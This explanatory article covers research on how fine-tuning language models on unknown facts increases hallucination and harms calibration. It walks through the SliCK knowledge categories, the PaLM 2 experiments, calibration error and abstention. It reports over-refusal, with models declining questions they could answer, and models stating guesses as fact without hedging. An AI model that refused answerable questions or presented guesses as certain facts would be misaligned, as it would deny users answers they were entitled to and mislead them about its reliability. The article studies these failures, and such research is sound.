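# How Fine-Tuning on New Knowledge and Domain Data Causes Hallucination and Miscalibration

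## What counts as a known fact, a hallucination and a calibrated answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers usually build it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and it learns many facts in the process. The result is called a base model. In post-training, they train the base model to respond usefully to requests. A standard method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with the answers they want and train the model to reproduce those answers.

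The answers in a fine-tuning set often contain facts that the base model has not learned. A common conjecture is that training on such facts encourages hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, because the model learns to give answers that nothing in its parameters supports. A related worry is that this training harms calibration, the match between how confident a model appears and how often it is right. Testing either idea requires measurable definitions of "knows", "hallucinates" and "is confident".

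We will use one example throughout: "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Toledo is a district of Belize, and its capital is Punta Gorda. This fact may have appeared in a model's pretraining data many times, once, or never. A fine-tuning set might contain the question as a prompt, with "Punta Gorda" as the target answer. Most experiments on this subject use closed-book question answering, in which researchers supply no documents or search tool, so the answer has to come from the model's parameters. This makes a wrong answer easier to interpret, because misleading retrieved text can't have caused it.

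### Sorting facts by what a model can produce

Before fine-tuning a model on new facts, an experimenter has to find out which facts are new to it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) devised a method for this, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), and applied it to Google's PaLM 2-S base model.

A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so each prompt begins with four solved examples of the same type. For Toledo District, these would be four other places with their capitals. The team drew ten sets of examples at random. With each set, they recorded one greedy answer, produced by taking the most probable token at every step (temperature 0), and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, a setting that sometimes selects less probable tokens. This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.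 An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

These answers are used to calculate P_Correct(q, a; M, T), an estimate of how likely model M is to produce the correct answer a to question q at temperature T. At T = 0, it is the share of the 10 greedy answers that are correct, and at T > 0, the share of the 160 sampled answers that are correct. Each of the four categories below is shown with the example that Gekhman and colleagues published.

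| Category | Condition | Question and correct answer | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct = 1 at T = 0 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | P_Correct between 0 and 1 at T = 0 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: sometimes Belmopan, sometimes Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct = 0 at T = 0, above 0 at T > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor; sampled: musician, journalist |
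| Unknown | P_Correct = 0 at both | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico; sampled: Washington, Texas |

The first three categories together make up the known facts. The Toledo question shows why one prompt is not enough. PaLM 2-S answered Punta Gorda or Belmopan, the national capital, depending on which four solved examples preceded the question. With a single prompt, chance would have determined whether the fact was classified as firmly known or as missed.

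The labels describe a fact in relation to one model, and the share of facts labeled Unknown varies widely by subject. Of the 81,700 training questions that the team sorted, about a third were Unknown to PaLM 2-S. The share was 53% for questions about where a person was born and under 5% for questions about which country a place is in. Two fine-tuning sets of the same size and accuracy can therefore contain very different amounts of new knowledge.

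SliCK is based on the explicit assumption that a model knows a fact if it can generate that fact when prompted. This can overestimate what the model knows, because one matching answer in 160 samples is enough to make a fact WeaklyKnown, and for a question with few plausible answers that match may be luck. It can also underestimate what the model knows, because exact matching rejects some correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong, and the rest were paraphrases or correct at a different level of detail.

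A deeper objection is that a model may store a fact that it never produces in an answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three open-weight models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. SliCK would almost certainly classify such a fact as Unknown. The paper proposes defining knowledge instead as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher, which does not require the model to generate an answer.

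Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it usually completes it correctly in a context like the original, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers correctly across four questions, with two phrasings in each direction. For example, knowing the capital of Toledo District includes being able to name the district whose capital is Punta Gorda. The strongest models they tested encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before they answered.

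SliCK is still useful. After fine-tuning on other facts, PaLM 2-S answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the label does identify facts that the model will almost always fail to produce. A rival test asked the model whether the correct answer was true and labelled the fact unknown when the probability of "true" was low. It did worse than SliCK when both labelled a similar share of questions unknown. Still, "Unknown" is best read as "not produced under these prompts". The label doesn't show whether the fact is absent from the parameters, and that difference matters a good deal when a model stops giving an answer it used to give.

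### Two failures under one name

A forgetting error is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. For example, a base model might answer "Punta Gorda" under every prompt, then answer "Belmopan" after fine-tuning on a few thousand other facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" only for errors of this kind. They allow that some of these errors may come from damaged recall, so "forgetting" does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the fact.

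A model gives an unfounded answer when it never knew the fact but gives a definite answer anyway, such as naming a town. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. PaLM 2-S made the same sort of error when it placed Benedict in Texas, and it did so before any fine-tuning.

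An unfounded answer can still be plausible, as Belmopan is in response to a question about a district of Belize. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), wrong answers can also repeat common human misconceptions, and a failed exact match does not by itself establish a hallucination, because the reference list may lack a valid alias.

Forgetting errors and unfounded answers have to be measured differently. To measure forgetting errors, Kaplan and colleagues tracked accuracy on held-out known facts as fine-tuning went on. The base model answers these facts correctly, and they never appear in the fine-tuning data. The study kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, sorted with a variant of SliCK that uses 20 runs of three examples each. Accuracy on held-out known facts doesn't measure unfounded answers, and neither does ordinary accuracy on unknown facts, since a made-up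 town and "I don't know" both score zero. To find unfounded answers, a researcher has to count how often the model gives an answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the fact.

It also decides what counts as an explanation or a cure. An account of how new facts disturb old ones can explain a forgetting error, but it has little to offer on the birthday of someone the model has no information about. A training method that protects stored facts will likewise leave the invented birthday alone, while a method that teaches the model to admit ignorance may do nothing to keep Punta Gorda in place. (Both kinds of failure are errors about the world. A summary that contradicts the document it summarises also goes by the name of hallucination, but it is a different problem.)

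### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence in an answer can mean several things. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 ways of measuring it into three families, each of which can be applied to the Toledo question.

The first is token probability. The model assigns a probability to each token of its answer, and a common summary is their geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. If "Punta" had a probability of 0.50 and "Gorda" after it had a probability of 0.98, the product would be 0.49 and the geometric mean 0.70.

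Agreement among samples measures a model's confidence without access to its probabilities. It is the count of the most frequent answer divided by n, the number of times the question is asked. If 14 of 20 samples are "Belmopan", the confidence in Belmopan is 0.70. Unlike P_Correct, which compares the samples with the true answer, agreement compares them only with each other. If Belmopan is wrong, a model that gives it every time has an agreement score of 1 and a P_Correct of 0.

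A model can also state its confidence in words. Researchers prompt it for an answer along with a probability or a rating on a verbal scale. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and mapped the steps to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. They also used a hybrid method, P(True), in which researchers ask the model whether a given answer is correct and read off the probability of the token "true".

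These measures can give different results for the same answer, and even a single measure can change with the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The token score, averaged over five models and four datasets, was 0.15 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. A claim that fine-tuning raised or lowered a model's confidence therefore means little unless the researchers measured confidence in the same way, under the same prompt, before and after fine-tuning.

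Whatever the measure, the definition of calibration is the same. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

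ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N the total number, accₘ the share of correct answers in the bin and confₘ the average confidence there.

Take 100 answers. The model gives 60 of them with confidence 0.9, and 70% of those are right; it gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6, and 55% of those are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14.

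Here the model is overconfident in both bins. Because the formula takes absolute values, underconfidence in one bin would not cancel overconfidence in another.

High accuracy does not guarantee a low ECE. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, answered 68% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.04. The version tuned to follow instructions, used in its normal chat format, was more accurate but less well calibrated, with 73% correct and an ECE of 0.24. They computed ECE over all four answer options, not just the chosen one.

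ECE can rise after fine-tuning even if the model expresses confidence exactly as it did before, because ECE also depends on accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that attaches the same confidence q to every answer. All its answers fall in one bin, so ECE = |a − q|, where a is its accuracy. If q is 0.8 and accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.60, ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Fine-tuning that causes forgetting errors would produce this pattern by itself. Yang and colleagues propose, among other remedies, comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.

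A model can have a perfect ECE of zero even when its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the worked example is right on 64 of its 100 answers (42 in one bin, 22 in the other), so its ECE would be zero if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.64. For this reason, many studies also report AUROC, the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one.

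### Declining to answer

Calibration concerns the confidence a model attaches to its answers, while abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A model can be well calibrated and never abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If it had attached a confidence of 0.24 to each of its answers, it would also have been almost perfectly calibrated, despite giving about three wrong answers for every right one.

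The opposite fault is over-refusal, which means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is useless. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that training which rewards refusal too heavily can lead a model to abstain on everything. Milder cases are easy to miss when only errors are counted. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking reduced GPT-4o's hallucination rate to zero, but the model also refused 10% of the questions it could have answered.

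Abstaining below a confidence threshold reduces errors but also withholds some correct answers. Suppose the model in the worked example abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.75. It then withholds the 40 answers given at 0.6, which reduces wrong answers from 36 to 18 and correct answers from 64 to 42. The 22 correct answers it withholds are over-refusals. Whether avoiding 18 errors justifies them depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking.

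## The experiment that tied hallucination to learning unknown facts

Fine-tuning changes several things about a model at once, including the format and length of its answers and the subjects it was trained on most recently. If the model then makes more factual errors, new facts in the training data are only one possible cause. To isolate that cause, Gekhman and colleagues kept the task, the answer format and the size of the fine-tuning set the same, and varied the share of the facts in that set that were Unknown to the PaLM 2 base model.

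### How the experiment worked

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a public dataset based on Wikidata, a large open database of facts. Each Wikidata entry links a subject to an object through a relation. For example, the relation "capital" links Toledo District to Punta Gorda, and EntityQuestions turns this into a question with a one-phrase answer. Every question about a capital has the same wording except for the place name.

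Facts like these are largely independent, so learning the capital of one district doesn't help a model with the capital of another. The fine-tuning set also did not contain the answers to the test questions, so if accuracy on them rises after fine-tuning, the model has become better at using facts from pretraining. If accuracy falls, the model has lost some of those facts or has become worse at producing them.

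The team trained on questions about 12 relations, including capitals, birthplaces, spouses and record labels. They kept seven more relations for a separate test, including organisation founders and book authors. After sorting the training questions with SliCK, they built fine-tuning sets of 6,142 questions each, in which the share of Unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%.

Each run lasted up to 50 epochs, or passes through the fine-tuning set. During training, the team measured accuracy on a development set, a separate group of questions used only to monitor progress. They then compared the model at two points. The first was the epoch with the best development accuracy, usually between the fifth and the tenth, when a developer using early stopping would end the run. The second, which they called convergence, was the end of the 50 epochs, when the model could reproduce practically every answer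 in its fine-tuning set, including the Unknown facts.

The accuracy figures below are percentages of test questions on which the model's answer exactly matched the reference. They look low (the best run described here reached about 44%) because the test set includes many facts that the base model produced rarely or not at all.

### Slow learning and late damage

A model has fitted a training example when it gives the target answer to that example's question. In the run where half the training examples were known and half were Unknown, the model fitted the known ones quickly and the Unknown ones much more slowly. When development accuracy peaked, the model had fitted most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it fitted the rest, development accuracy fell.

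The difference in speed makes sense given how SliCK defines its categories. If the base model already answers "Punta Gorda" under some prompts, training only has to make that answer somewhat more likely. None of the base model's 170 answers connected Benedict with Hubbard County, so training has to build that connection, which takes repeated passes.

The timing suggests that the harm comes from learning Unknown facts, not just from seeing them. But two other explanations fit the same curve. Every set has the same size, so a set with more Unknown facts has fewer known ones, and the model may have had fewer useful examples to learn from. Making 50 passes over any small set might also cause overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse at everything else.

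To test both possibilities, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples from the mixed sets without replacing them, then trained again. At early stopping, the full and filtered sets led to almost the same test accuracy. The Unknown examples had neither helped nor hurt by then, and sets with a large Unknown share did worse only because they contained fewer known examples. At convergence, the full sets led to lower accuracy than the filtered ones, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. With the filtered sets, accuracy was nearly the same at early stopping and at convergence.

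Some of the protection from filtering might come from lighter training. If filtering removes half the examples, 50 passes through the rest update the model's parameters about half as many times. But the team also trained a model on a full-sized set containing only HighlyKnown facts, and its accuracy fell only from 40.5% at early stopping to 40.0% at convergence. So heavy training on facts the model knows well does not cause the decline.

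### What each category of fact does to the model

That run was one of a series in which the team trained on one SliCK category at a time. They also trained on a natural mix, which kept the categories in the proportions found in the data. Each cell below gives test accuracy at early stopping, then at convergence.

| Fine-tuning set | All test facts | HighlyKnown test facts | MaybeKnown test facts |
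|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Training on Unknown facts alone reduced accuracy by far the most. After 50 epochs, overall accuracy had fallen from 37.5% to 25.8%. Accuracy had fallen from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown test facts, which were unrelated to the training facts and which the base model had answered correctly under all ten prompts.

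Training to convergence instead of stopping early did raise accuracy slightly on two groups of test facts, from 6.5% to 12.2% on WeaklyKnown facts and from 0.6% to 3.2% on Unknown facts. One plausible reason is that the base model's preferred answers to these questions were already wrong, so almost any change in how it ranked answers had a chance of improving accuracy. On HighlyKnown facts, the preferred answers were right, so such a change could only lower accuracy.

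The WeaklyKnown row shows that the boundary between known and Unknown facts is blurred. SliCK counts WeaklyKnown facts as known, yet training on them to convergence cut accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts to 73.5%, a loss of more than 20 points. The damage seems to depend on how far training has to move the model from the answers it would already have given. A filter that removes only Unknown facts would therefore leave some harmful examples in the training data.

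MaybeKnown was the best single category to train on. Training on HighlyKnown examples preserved HighlyKnown test facts slightly better (98.7% against 98.4%), but at early stopping that model answered only 60.1% of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on MaybeKnown examples. A model trained only on questions with one obvious answer gets no practice at cases like Toledo District, where Punta Gorda competes with Belmopan. Training on MaybeKnown facts may teach it to choose correctly between competing answers. The natural mix had almost the same overall accuracy as the MaybeKnown set at early stopping (43.5%), but it lost 1.7 points by convergence, while the MaybeKnown set lost only 0.4.

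In these rows, the model trained only on Unknown facts scored 37.5% at early stopping, six points below the MaybeKnown model, although it had barely begun to fit its training set. Unknown facts were "neutral" at that point in the sense that they had done little harm, but they had taken the place of examples that could have taught the model more.

### Putting a number on each fitted example

To estimate the size of the effect, Gekhman and colleagues recorded three quantities after each epoch of their runs: test accuracy, the number of known training examples that the model had fitted, and the number of Unknown ones. They then fitted a linear regression:

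Accuracy = β₀ + β_known × (N_known / |D|) + β_unknown × (N_unknown / |D|)

Here |D| is the size of the fine-tuning set, and N_known and N_unknown count only the examples that the model has fitted so far. For test questions about the 12 training relations, the estimates were

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (N_known / |D|) − 8.3 × (N_unknown / |D|)

with an R² of 0.86, meaning that the equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If the model fits known examples amounting to a tenth of the set, predicted accuracy rises by 0.73 points. If it fits the same number of Unknown examples, predicted accuracy falls by 0.83 points. An Unknown example that the model has not yet fitted does not enter the equation at all.

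Consider a set that is half known and half Unknown, with 3,071 examples of each. Suppose that at early stopping the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. These rates are assumptions, chosen to match the description "most of the known and few of the Unknown". The fitted known examples then make up 0.45 of the set and the fitted Unknown examples 0.05, so

Early stopping: 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 = 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8

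At convergence the model has fitted everything, and both shares are 0.5:

Convergence: 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4

The predicted drop is 3.4 points. In the actual run with a half-Unknown set, accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The prediction depends on the assumed fitting rates, but the largest drop it can give is 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which assumes the model had fitted every known example and no Unknown ones by early stopping. The equation's estimate is therefore about right, perhaps a little low.

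The equation is less accurate at predicting the scores themselves. Its highest possible prediction for a half-Unknown set is 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, but the model reached 43.0%. A miss of two or three points on a single run is not alarming, since one set of coefficients has to cover every run and every epoch, but it makes the equation more useful for comparing two stages of training than for predicting a score.

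The straight line also understates the damage from a set made up entirely of Unknown facts. The equation predicts a drop of at most 8.3 points, but the observed drop was 11.7. Gekhman and colleagues say the tendency to hallucinate grows linearly as the model learns new facts. That describes mixed sets reasonably well, but the last known examples in a set may limit the drop more than the equation implies.

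The regression also cannot, on its own, separate the effect of learning Unknown examples from the effect of training for longer, because the number of fitted Unknown examples grows as training continues. The evidence for a causal effect comes mainly from the filtering test and from the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown runs, in which long training did almost no harm.

### Damage to relations that never appeared in training

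The test questions so far covered the same 12 relations as the training questions. A model might have learned to answer badly only on those question forms, such as by naming an unlikely county whenever a question begins "Where is". To check this, the team also tested seven relations that they had kept out of fine-tuning, including questions about founders and authors.

The pattern was the same but weaker on questions about the held-back relations. Accuracy was lower for sets with a larger share of Unknown facts, and most of the harm came after the model had fitted those facts. The largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the training relations. The regression gave coefficients of +3.2 for fitted known examples and −3.0 for fitted Unknown ones, with an R² of 0.95. Both coefficients are less than half as large as those for the training relations.

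Teaching a model where unfamiliar places are can make it worse at naming who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the model learns a general behaviour of giving answers that its stored knowledge does not support. The result does not establish that idea, because if learning new facts damages stored ones, the damage could also extend to other kinds of facts. The effect was smaller on unfamiliar relations, which is compatible with either explanation.

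### What the accuracy scores leave out

The study's title refers to hallucination, but its main experiments measure accuracy. The justification is that every fine-tuned model got nearly all the Unknown test questions wrong, so any large difference in accuracy between two models must come from facts the base model knew to some degree. A lower score therefore means more wrong answers to questions the model could previously answer.

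This reasoning works well for forgetting errors, which are clearest in the HighlyKnown column. It works less well for WeaklyKnown facts, because the base model's greedy answers to those were already wrong. It gives no information about unfounded answers, which score zero both before and after fine-tuning.

The main experiments also did not train the model to abstain, since every target in the fine-tuning sets was a definite answer. The decline in accuracy therefore came from training on Unknown facts paired with answers. When the team changed the Unknown examples' targets to "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model still answered no longer fell with longer training.

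The authors acknowledge that they tested only one model. One reason is that SliCK needed about 14 million answers to sort the training questions before any fine-tuning began, and another model would need its own labels. They also note that their answers were only a few words long. A biography or a medical summary contains many claims, some known and some not, so a single label for the whole example would mean little. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) later studied long answers using Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. It reports fewer hallucinations when the training answers contained only claims that the base model knew, but also lower factual coverage and more unnecessary refusals.

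Later experiments suggest that the damage can come much sooner than it did in the PaLM 2 model, which showed little damage at the point where a careful developer would stop training. Few developers pass through a fine-tuning set 50 times, so if the damage generally appeared only near convergence, the finding would amount to a warning against overtraining.

### Later results on Qwen and Llama

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the decline on Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B) and Llama 3.1 8B. As in the original experiment, it did not occur when the training set contained only known facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented biographies. When all the training facts for one kind of question were new, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half after three epochs.

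The closest parallel to the category results is *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, by Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025). They also used EntityQuestions, with five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but sorted facts by how often the base model completed them correctly across 21 sentence templates, with ten samples each. They trained the models on ten location topics for one epoch and tested them on those topics and 14 others.

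Llama 3 8B again did best when trained on facts it had already completed correctly some of the time, and the advantage again carried over to other topics. With 1,920 training examples, it averaged 45.5% on the training topics after training on facts it had never completed correctly. After training on facts it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time, it averaged 57.5%, the best result of any group. On the 14 other topics, the averages were 46.2% and 53.7%. All these averages give equal weight to five levels of prior knowledge, so they are not comparable with the PaLM 2 scores.

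The effect also appeared in a larger model, Llama 3 70B. On the training-topic facts it had known best, its accuracy was 72.1% after training on facts it had never completed correctly and 89.8% after training on facts it knew well. This gap of almost 18 points appeared after one pass through the data, so extreme overtraining is unlikely to explain it.

Ye and colleagues also found that accuracy peaked at 240 training examples whichever group of facts they used. Adding more examples often lowered it, even when the model already knew the added facts. This was unexpected given the original study, in which thousands of well-known examples did almost no harm to PaLM 2. New facts made the decline steeper in the Llama models, but they were evidently not its only cause.

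The effect also appears when developers train only a small set of added parameters. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 Unknown facts using LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed. They counted a negative shift when a fact moved to a lower category, such as from HighlyKnown to Unknown. Without extra examples to soften the effect, the rate of negative shifts was 0.05 after training on one new fact, 0.25 after ten and 0.15 after fifty. The model lost known facts each time, but the loss did not grow steadily with the number of new facts, although the PaLM 2 regression might suggest that it would.

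A model can also lose recall of old facts without question-and-answer training. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a pretrained model learned new facts from documents that stated them. Its recall of old facts rose slightly at first and then dropped. When the new facts were about real entities, recall of old facts kept falling even after the model had learned all the new ones. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of old facts collapsed before the model could produce almost any of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and later declined again. The old facts that the model recalled again without further training on them cannot have been erased when it first failed to produce them.

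## The view that fine-tuning teaches a model to guess

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that their model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, because its accuracy also fell on relations it had never trained on. By 2021, AI safety researchers were already discussing the argument that a model trained to copy people who know more than it does will learn to write as if it knew what they know.

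### The argument from imitation

The argument has four premises.

1. Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation, because it raises the probability that the model produces answers that people have written.
2. The writers often know things that the model does not. A writer may have looked up a birthplace on a page that is not in the prompt.
3. People who know a fact usually just state it. They don't hedge or ask for help, so a model that imitates them accurately will hedge and ask just as rarely.
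4. The model still has to name a particular place. Its best prediction of the writer's words is an average over everything the writer might have known, weighted by how probable the model finds each possibility.

The last premise can be written as P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h), where x is the answer and h is the information that the writer had and the model lacks. Sampling an answer from P(x) is equivalent to drawing a value of h from P(h) and then answering as a person who had observed that value would, so the model in effect makes a guess and states it as fact.

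Suppose a model is fine-tuned on questions about birthplaces, each with a definite answer. For a new person, it gives Leeds a probability of 40%, York 30% and Hull 30%. A writer who knew the birthplace would name it, so the model also names a city, sampling each with the probability it assigned. If those probabilities are accurate, a sampled answer is right with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. Greedy decoding always gives Leeds, which is right 40% of the time. Either way, the reader sees a plain statement with no sign that it is more likely wrong than right.

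Adding a few honest admissions of ignorance to the training data doesn't solve the problem. If the writers answered "I don't know" to 5% of such questions, a model that imitates them well would do so about 5% of the time. It would give that answer when a writer probably wouldn't know, regardless of whether the model itself has the information.

A model can also know more than the writers it imitates, in which case it will ask for information it doesn't need or hedge about things it could have stated. A mismatch can arise even without a hidden fact. If a model is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates, it will use a calculator as rarely as they do, which is too rarely given its own ability.

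In practice, developers can't put everything the writer knew into the prompt, because too much of it is implicit. If they leave something out, the model guesses without indicating that anything is missing.

### Schulman's and Goldberg's versions

The argument reached a wider audience in April 2023 through a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman said that a language model contains a kind of knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and that fine-tuning teaches it a function that turns those facts into answers. If the graph links *Star Wars* with science fiction, training on a question about the film's genre teaches the model to give correct answers. If the graph doesn't contain the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the answer "Solo" teaches the model to give answers that its graph doesn't contain.

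Schulman applied this view to the small models that developers were then training on the output of ChatGPT, which had much more knowledge. He expected the small models to learn both to follow instructions and to hallucinate more.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the case and limited it to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. It doesn't apply to requests to summarise a supplied text or write a story. When a model is trained on such knowledge questions, Goldberg argued, "supervised training teaches the model to lie". If the model doesn't know the answer to a training question, it may memorise that one answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but of little use, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Developers want the model to generalise, and they can't easily avoid questions it can't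 answer because they don't know what it knows.

Goldberg also applied the argument to models trained on another model's output. The two models have learned different facts, so the student may learn to invent answers to questions that only the teacher can answer, and to abstain on questions it could have answered but the teacher could not.

Readers raised two objections under Goldberg's essay. The first was that supervised models hallucinated less than base models in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This objection is weaker than it looks because the paper measured hallucination on tasks with a supplied text, tasks that Goldberg had excluded. The second, stronger objection was to Schulman's assumption that fine-tuning changes only how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters that hold the knowledge,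 so training on "Solo" may simply teach the model the film's title.

In the PaLM 2 experiments, the model had fitted few of the Unknown facts early in training, so its knowledge had changed little and Schulman's account was roughly right. Accuracy fell later, as the model memorised those facts one by one, although Goldberg thought such memorising harmless. Either memorising itself does damage, or the model learns the habit of guessing along with the individual answers. The accuracy scores would not have shown an early increase in unfounded answers.

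### What the training loss rewards

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalises overconfident probabilities. The loss on each example is −log of the probability that the model gave to the target answer, so the loss is large when that probability is low. This is a reason not to read the imitation argument as a claim that fine-tuning makes a model's probabilities overconfident.

The table covers many questions like the one about Leeds, York and Hull. The target is the model's first choice in 40% of them and each of the other two answers in 30%. Every answer counts as a single token, and all logarithms are natural.

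| Probability of Leeds, York, Hull and "I don't know" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0 | 1.09 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 1.84 |
| 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.50 | 1.78 |

Loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate. Assigning too much probability to "Leeds" raises the loss, but so does saying "I don't know" half the time, because no writer in the training set did. So the argument gives much more direct reason to expect unhedged wording than distorted token probabilities. A model could state "Leeds" without hedging while still assigning that token an accurate probability of 0.40.

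Kalai and colleagues give a short proof that a sufficiently flexible base model should end up roughly calibrated in a limited sense, which concerns the total probability it gives to all outputs above some probability threshold. If that total is too high or too low, the loss can be lowered by multiplying the probabilities of those outputs by some common factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. Training has therefore not reached a minimum if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. They cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

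This reasoning is weaker when the model sees a small fine-tuning set many times. Each question has one fixed target, so the model can keep reducing its loss by pushing that target's probability towards 1. It is then memorising the targets, so accurate probabilities on the training questions no longer imply accurate probabilities on new ones.

### Changing the guess by changing the labels

If a model learns how to respond to unfamiliar questions from the unfamiliar examples in its training data, then changing the answers in those examples should change its errors. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

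They started from the difference in how hard the examples are to learn. For a familiar question, the base model already has some link between question and answer that training can strengthen. For an unfamiliar one it has little to build on, but it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers unfamiliar questions tend to have. Kang and colleagues call the best such response a "blind guess":

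P_unf(y) = argmin over P(y) of Σᵢ L(P(y), sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, L is the loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. The question doesn't appear in P(y), so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the distribution of target answers among the unfamiliar examples. If a fifth of the unfamiliar birthplace questions had the answer "London", the blind guess would be London a fifth of the time. The model with 40/30/30 probabilities can guess slightly better because it has some information about the person.

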